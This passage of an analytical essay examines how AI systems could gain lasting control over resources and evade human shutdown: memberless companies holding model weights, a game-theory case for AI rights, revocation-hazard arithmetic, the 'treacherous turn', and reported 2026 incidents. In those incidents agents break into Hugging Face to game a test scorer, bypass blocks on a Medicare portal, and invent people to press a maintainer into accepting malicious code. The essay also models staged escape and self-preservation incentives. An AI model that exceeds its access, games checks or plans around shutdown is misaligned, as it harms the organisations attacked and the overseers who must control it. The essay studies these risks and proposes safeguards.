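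Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two companies could avoid it by each becoming the other's only member. Other legal scholars dispute his reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki took the danger seriously and worried that founders could register such companies wherever the law was most permissive.

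If the scheme worked, the company could own a building, servers and a copy of the model's weights. It would have no principal, and Fagan's rule for untraceable AI wouldn't apply because the register would name the owner. The system would then be in nearly the same position as a human owner. People could still take the property away through a lawsuit or a change in the law, but this would normally take far longer than cancelling a credential. They could stop the machines sooner if the company still relied on others for electricity or repairs.

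| Route | What the AI system gets | Who could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Payments for its computing | The trustee, whoever enforces the trust, or a court |
| Company with members | A company that carries out its decisions | The members, the directors or a court |
| Company without members | The same, with no owner to overrule it | A court, at the request of state officials or creditors |
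| Legal personality | Rights in its own name | Courts and legislators |

### Personhood laws and the power to switch off

American states that have legislated on AI personhood have mostly ruled it out. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers. A law that only denies personhood to AI does not obviously block Bayern's scheme, because the legal person there is the company, but Ohio's bill would come closer to doing so.

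In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission did not propose such a law.

Legal status would not by itself protect a system from whoever runs it. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) imagines a wealthy novelist who depends for decades on an AI companion. Marriage can bring joint property and a right to inherit without a will, so an AI spouse might acquire a good deal of property. But the company that supplied the companion could change its personality, restrict what it said or shut it down. Cheong opposes such marriages partly because a bond that depends on company policy and continued payments is "a subscription". To protect the system, the law would have to limit the company's rights over it as well as recognise the marriage.

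### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that people should give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their reason is human safety, and it applies whether or not AI systems can suffer. The article is about AI systems that have their own goals and can plan around what people will do. These systems are too powerful for people to be sure of controlling, but not powerful enough to win a fight with few losses.

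Under current law, an AI system would belong to its developer, who would want to replace it if its goals differed too much from the developer's own. For example, a system that shared 40 per cent of the developer's goals would be worth much less to the developer than one that shared 80 per cent. The system would therefore expect to be shut down or retrained, and would have a reason to prevent this. People who knew that would have more reason to shut it down or retrain it before it could resist.

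The preprint models this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and for the AI it means permanently removing people's power.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

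People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if both held back.

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. The order reflects the assumptions that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

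Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be switched off would help only in some versions of the game. Suppose people could make the AI work mostly for them but had to treat it well enough that it got 1,500 and they got 3,500. The AI would prefer this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AI alone. This works because there is 5,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

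### Why trade might keep the peace

Courts could not enforce a treaty between people and AI systems, because whoever won a war could abolish the courts. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which people supply computing time in return for the design of a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every completed trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

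The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise people could seize whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue for damage, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein mention inquisitors in Portugal who targeted the richest Jewish merchants because they could extort their wealth by threatening an inquisition. Companies already have all three rights, although they too pursue their own goals.

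Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These groups all needed food, shelter and safety, which an AI system might not. Trade also doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

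### What revocation does to the bargain

Future trades are worth less to an AI system if people may cut it off before it can make them. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability q that people take everything the system has and shut it down for good. If it keeps the benefit of earlier trades, its expected total is

3 + 3(1 − q) + 3(1 − q)² + ... = 3/q

Trade is worth more to the system than the 5,000 from a successful attack only if q, the chance of revocation per trade, is below 0.06 per cent. At one trade a day, that is a revocation hazard of about 0.22 a year, so people would end the arrangement after about four and a half years on average. If the system expects less time than that, a successful attack would be worth more to it than trade. If the system gained ten times as much from each trade, the limit would rise to a hazard of about 2.2 a year.

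Ordinary discounting has the same effect. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000, and trade would never yield more than attack.

The system's fear of an attack matters too. Trade makes peace stable if both sides expect it, but if each expects the other to attack, both still do better by attacking. Let V be the total value of trade to the AI. If it thinks people will attack with probability p, it should trade only if

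p < (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000)

| Value of trade to the AI (V) | Highest chance of attack at which it should still trade |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

A trading relationship is therefore fragile if it is worth only slightly more to the system than an attack. In this model, the power to revoke does harm only to the extent that the system expects people to use it. An operator who could switch the system off, but would lose a fortune by doing so, might seem less threatening than one who has limited powers but often uses them.

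### Whether rights would make AI systems too powerful

An AI system with property rights could buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and might later attack from a much stronger position. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make little difference when a system is very weak or very powerful. People could still control a weak system after granting it rights, while a very powerful one could defeat them anyway. For moderately powerful systems, their model predicts war without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it. But such a system could use the delay to become so strong that it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them.

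They would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from buying weapons and from improving themselves without human oversight, and could require them to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped a system escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Courts could enforce these duties by fining a system that owns property, but a system that owns nothing and expects to be shut down has nothing to lose by breaking them.

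This reply relies heavily on the prediction of war. Suppose that without rights war is certain and people would lose half the time. With rights, the chance of war falls to 30 per cent, but people would lose any war that occurred. Rights then reduce the risk of defeat from 50 to 30 per cent. If people can usually withdraw access safely, however, the chance of war without rights might be only 20 per cent and the risk of defeat 10 per cent, so granting rights would triple the risk of defeat to 30 per cent.

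Salib and Goldstein also argue that a system which lacked only resources could get them without rights, by persuading people or copying itself across the internet. That may become true, but replication tests so far have used unusually easy conditions and agents have earned little, so legal property would give current systems resources they can't easily get on their own.

### If people have little to sell

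Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to offer even after AI systems become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

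An AI short of chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power for something more valuable. The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need. If energy were scarce, keeping people alive would use energy that the AI could put to better use, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people die.

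Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on, especially if AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as in Kulveit and colleagues' harsher scenario. People's labour gives them a stronger position until AI systems become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Salib and Goldstein suggest preserving some of that strength by forbidding AI systems to improve at certain tasks that people do better, though people would lose the benefit of cheaper work.

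### Whether people could promise not to revoke the rights

A legislature that grants AI systems rights can repeal them, and people who expect those systems to grow stronger have a reason to repeal them early. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would leave the rights in place because they profit from trade with AI systems. Governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies can't vote, because doing so would drive away their business. Assadi also relies on self-interest to argue that AI systems would respect human property.

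Salib and Goldstein also recommend granting rights before AI systems become dangerous. People could still force weaker systems to work for nothing, so giving up that free work to trade with them would be a credible sign of good faith. They argue that if AI systems did something frightening, people would probably unite against the systems, and the rights would be unlikely to stand in the way. This is their answer to critics who might worry that people could never take the rights back.

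That answer should reassure people, but it would make the promise less credible to an AI system, which could lose all its rights because of what another system did. Suppose each system has a 0.01 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster that ends the rights of all of them. With 1,000 independent systems, each would face a hazard of losing its rights of about 0.1 a year, below the limit of 0.22 in the daily-trade example. With 10,000 systems, the hazard would be about 1 a year, well above that limit.

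Courts could limit the hazard by punishing only the system responsible, as they do with companies. This would be harder if the system were one of thousands of copies of a model, because the other copies might have the same fault.

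## Whether a brief period of borrowed access is enough for catastrophe

An AI system that could achieve all its goals in a week wouldn't need rights, an income or its own server. A stolen password might be enough if nobody revoked it during that week. But rights that people might repeal within a few years would be of little use to a system whose goal was to govern for a century.

### Ruling, destroying and gaining a foothold

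An AI that ruled people would have to keep its power year after year. To have an even chance of ruling for fifty years, it could face at most about a 1.4 per cent chance each year of having something essential taken away. Owning what it needed would keep the risk that low, and people's dependence on it might too. If hospitals and banks could not run without the AI, it might rule for decades on other people's computers. Either way, a brief period of access is not enough for this kind of rule, because withdrawal has to stay practically impossible for a very long time.

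An AI that set out to kill a great many people might need access only briefly. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the AI that helped make it has been shut down, so the AI would need access only until the disease could spread on its own. Other harms require continued access. If an AI shut down a power grid, engineers would begin repairs, and the AI could prolong the blackout only if it could still get in and undo their work. People might die in the meantime, but cutting off the AI's access would save lives.

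A catastrophic act may be brief but require long preparation. Making a weapon takes equipment, materials and usually people to do the physical work, and the AI system needs access to all of them until the weapon is finished. Borrowed access is therefore most dangerous where the preparations are short or look like ordinary business.

A system might also use brief access to gain more secure access. A hidden copy, a sealed key or a company without members would each help, but none gives possession in one step, so the system would probably need several steps. Suppose it starts with access at a hazard of 12 a year and needs a week to reduce the hazard to 1, then a month to reduce it to 0.1, then a year to reach possession. It would keep its access through all three stages about 66 per cent of the time. If each stage also had only an even chance of working, and one failure exposed the plan, the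 chance of reaching possession would fall to about 8 per cent. In this example, losing access too soon is a smaller obstacle than making every stage work.

### Whether a system would wait

AI Impacts points out that an AI which killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, so a system that wants to survive has a good reason to wait until it is self-sufficient. Waiting also makes sense for a system that wants to rule. Bostrom called this pattern a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and turns on them only once it can win.

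An AI system that waits to act risks being replaced first. Suppose an attempt today has a 1 per cent chance of success, and an attempt in ten years would have a 50 per cent chance. Waiting gives the system better odds only if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of still being in use by then. If the risk of replacement is constant over time, this requires an average lifetime of at least 2.6 years. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT. A system with that average lifetime would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so it would have better odds if it acted now, even with a 1 per cent chance of success.

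A system has a reason to hold back if its successors will share its aims. It then loses little by being replaced, while a failed attempt could alert people and spoil the successors' chances. A system that expects its developer to train different aims into the next model lacks this reason. Salib and Goldstein's game assumes a system with that expectation.

A system indifferent to its own survival might still wait until it could do the harm it intended, but it could reach that point long before it was self-sufficient. A system could also act early by mistake, because it overestimated its strength or thought it was in a simulation.

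The argument for waiting also has to hold for every system that could cause the harm. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of acting early in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be 63 per cent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents with some safeguards off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and have no direct internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they were looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn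 how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI says they went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. According to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline, Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Three days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, though it did not know at the time who was responsible.

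OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Within days OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model that had done most of the work.

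OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

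### Medicare and the AISI tests

The Medicare case began with a request for research into medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent bypassed the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of non-public program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or kept a way to get back in.

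The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, makes it possible to divide up the delay:

- OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, which it had done by 12 August after reviewing billions of past runs.
- It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.
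- The agency took the last five days. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, staff saw it the next afternoon, and they took the portal offline on 15 September after confirming the flaw.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

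AISI found its own case much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

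| Incident | Start | Detection | End of access | Damage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July, on its production systems | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI's alert on 19 July, with the link made on 20 July | 13 July at Hugging Face; OpenAI stopped the main model by 25 July | Code run on 41 production workers (server programs); four private code repositories and some private data copied |
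| Medicare | 18 June | OpenAI by 12 August; Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September | No evidence of continuing access; portal offline on 15 September | Non-public files read and one test file written; no evidence of access to patient records |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | No real-world harm found |

### Why these agents did not wait

The agents at OpenAI had little reason to be patient, because they were trying to pass a test and a passing score was no use to them after the test ended. A ten-year takeover plan would be useless to a system with an aim like that, but such a system might do a great deal of damage in an afternoon if doing so helped with its task.

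Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers they needed. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they didn't simply submit them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the other agents. Failing a task is not much like dying, so this is weak evidence about how a system would act if its survival were at stake. But it suggests that a system's concern for its own success won't always restrain it when it is working with others.

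The AISI runs are harder to interpret. In several, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. In others, it had the instructions it needed and broke the rules anyway. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation could cause real harm without considering what people would do to it afterwards.

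None of this shows how common it is for AI systems to wait for a better opportunity, because a system that was waiting would have done nothing for anyone to report.

### Two readings of the same record

These incidents can be read as reassuring because people ended the access each time and found limited damage. Hugging Face shut out its attackers about two days after they reached its production systems, without knowing who ran them. A victim can evidently withdraw access to its own property even when the operator has noticed nothing. Even 88 days would have been a very short time in power for a system that hoped to rule. In Australia, the deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

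On the other reading, the people responsible for the agents often learned what the agents had done only after it was over. OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and its record of the Medicare breach came weeks after the event. The delay did little harm when the agent had only read some files. But if the agent had released something that could spread by itself, withdrawing its access in August would have done almost nothing to stop it.

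AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get.

Brief access also led to more access in small ways. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on the shared service, and used it to regain administrator access. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Some of what these runs gained therefore remained usable after they ended. This was still far from possession, since the operators could stop the later runs too.

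The cases provide very little evidence about catastrophic harm. The agents at OpenAI did limited damage partly because they were pursuing test scores, and more damage would not have helped them. Nobody knows what a hostile system could have done with the same access. Breaking into a company's servers is also poor evidence of an ability to make a disease or start a war, both of which depend on equipment and people outside the network.

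The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software from its ordinary products. That should make such attacks rarer when customers use the models. But OpenAI also found that the agents had mostly tried to deceive automatic graders and had made little effort to deceive human reviewers. A system that hid from people might take longer to find, and some cases may still be undiscovered. By the time of the Australian inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was still searching its records.

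### Buying time before an irreversible act

If harm would be irreversible, people have to detect the plan before its last step. A compulsory delay before that step can give them more time. Suppose people would detect a hostile plan at a constant rate from the moment the system requests the final action, taking D days on average. With a delay of H days, they would detect the plan in time with probability 1 − e^(−H/D). The table uses the detection times from the three incidents as examples of D, though each is a single observation rather than an average.

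| Average time to detect (D) | One-day delay | One-week delay | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as at AISI | 28% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 days, as at OpenAI in July | 12% | 58% | 98% |
| 54 days, as with Medicare | 2% | 12% | 43% |

A delay is therefore of little use without good monitoring. It would also be intolerable for ordinary work, such as a purchasing agent's emails, if each one were held for a week. It makes more sense for the few actions people can't undo, such as ordering dangerous biological material or changing software that runs on millions of machines.

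Limits on what a single action can do would help in the same places. The software project in the AISI case already had such a limit, because a person had to approve each change before it took effect. OpenAI had given many of its test machines the same credential for the shared service, which the agents exploited to get administrator rights. OpenAI has since removed that credential from new work. AISI is adding monitors that can block an action during a run and will require staff to justify internet access for each test.

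Someone also has to be willing to stop a test even when the evidence of a problem is weak. No customers depend on a test, so pausing one should be far easier than removing Claude from the Pentagon. By the earlier decision rule, even a small chance of a serious escape would justify the lost time. OpenAI says it is now defining which warning signs require escalation and who may pause or end the activity.

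Faster reporting would matter most when access is still open or another system might use the same flaw. On 10 November, Australia accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents by a fixed deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within three days of recording it, and nothing else had changed, Services Australia would have closed the flaw after 62 days instead of 88, but the agent would still have read the files on the first day.
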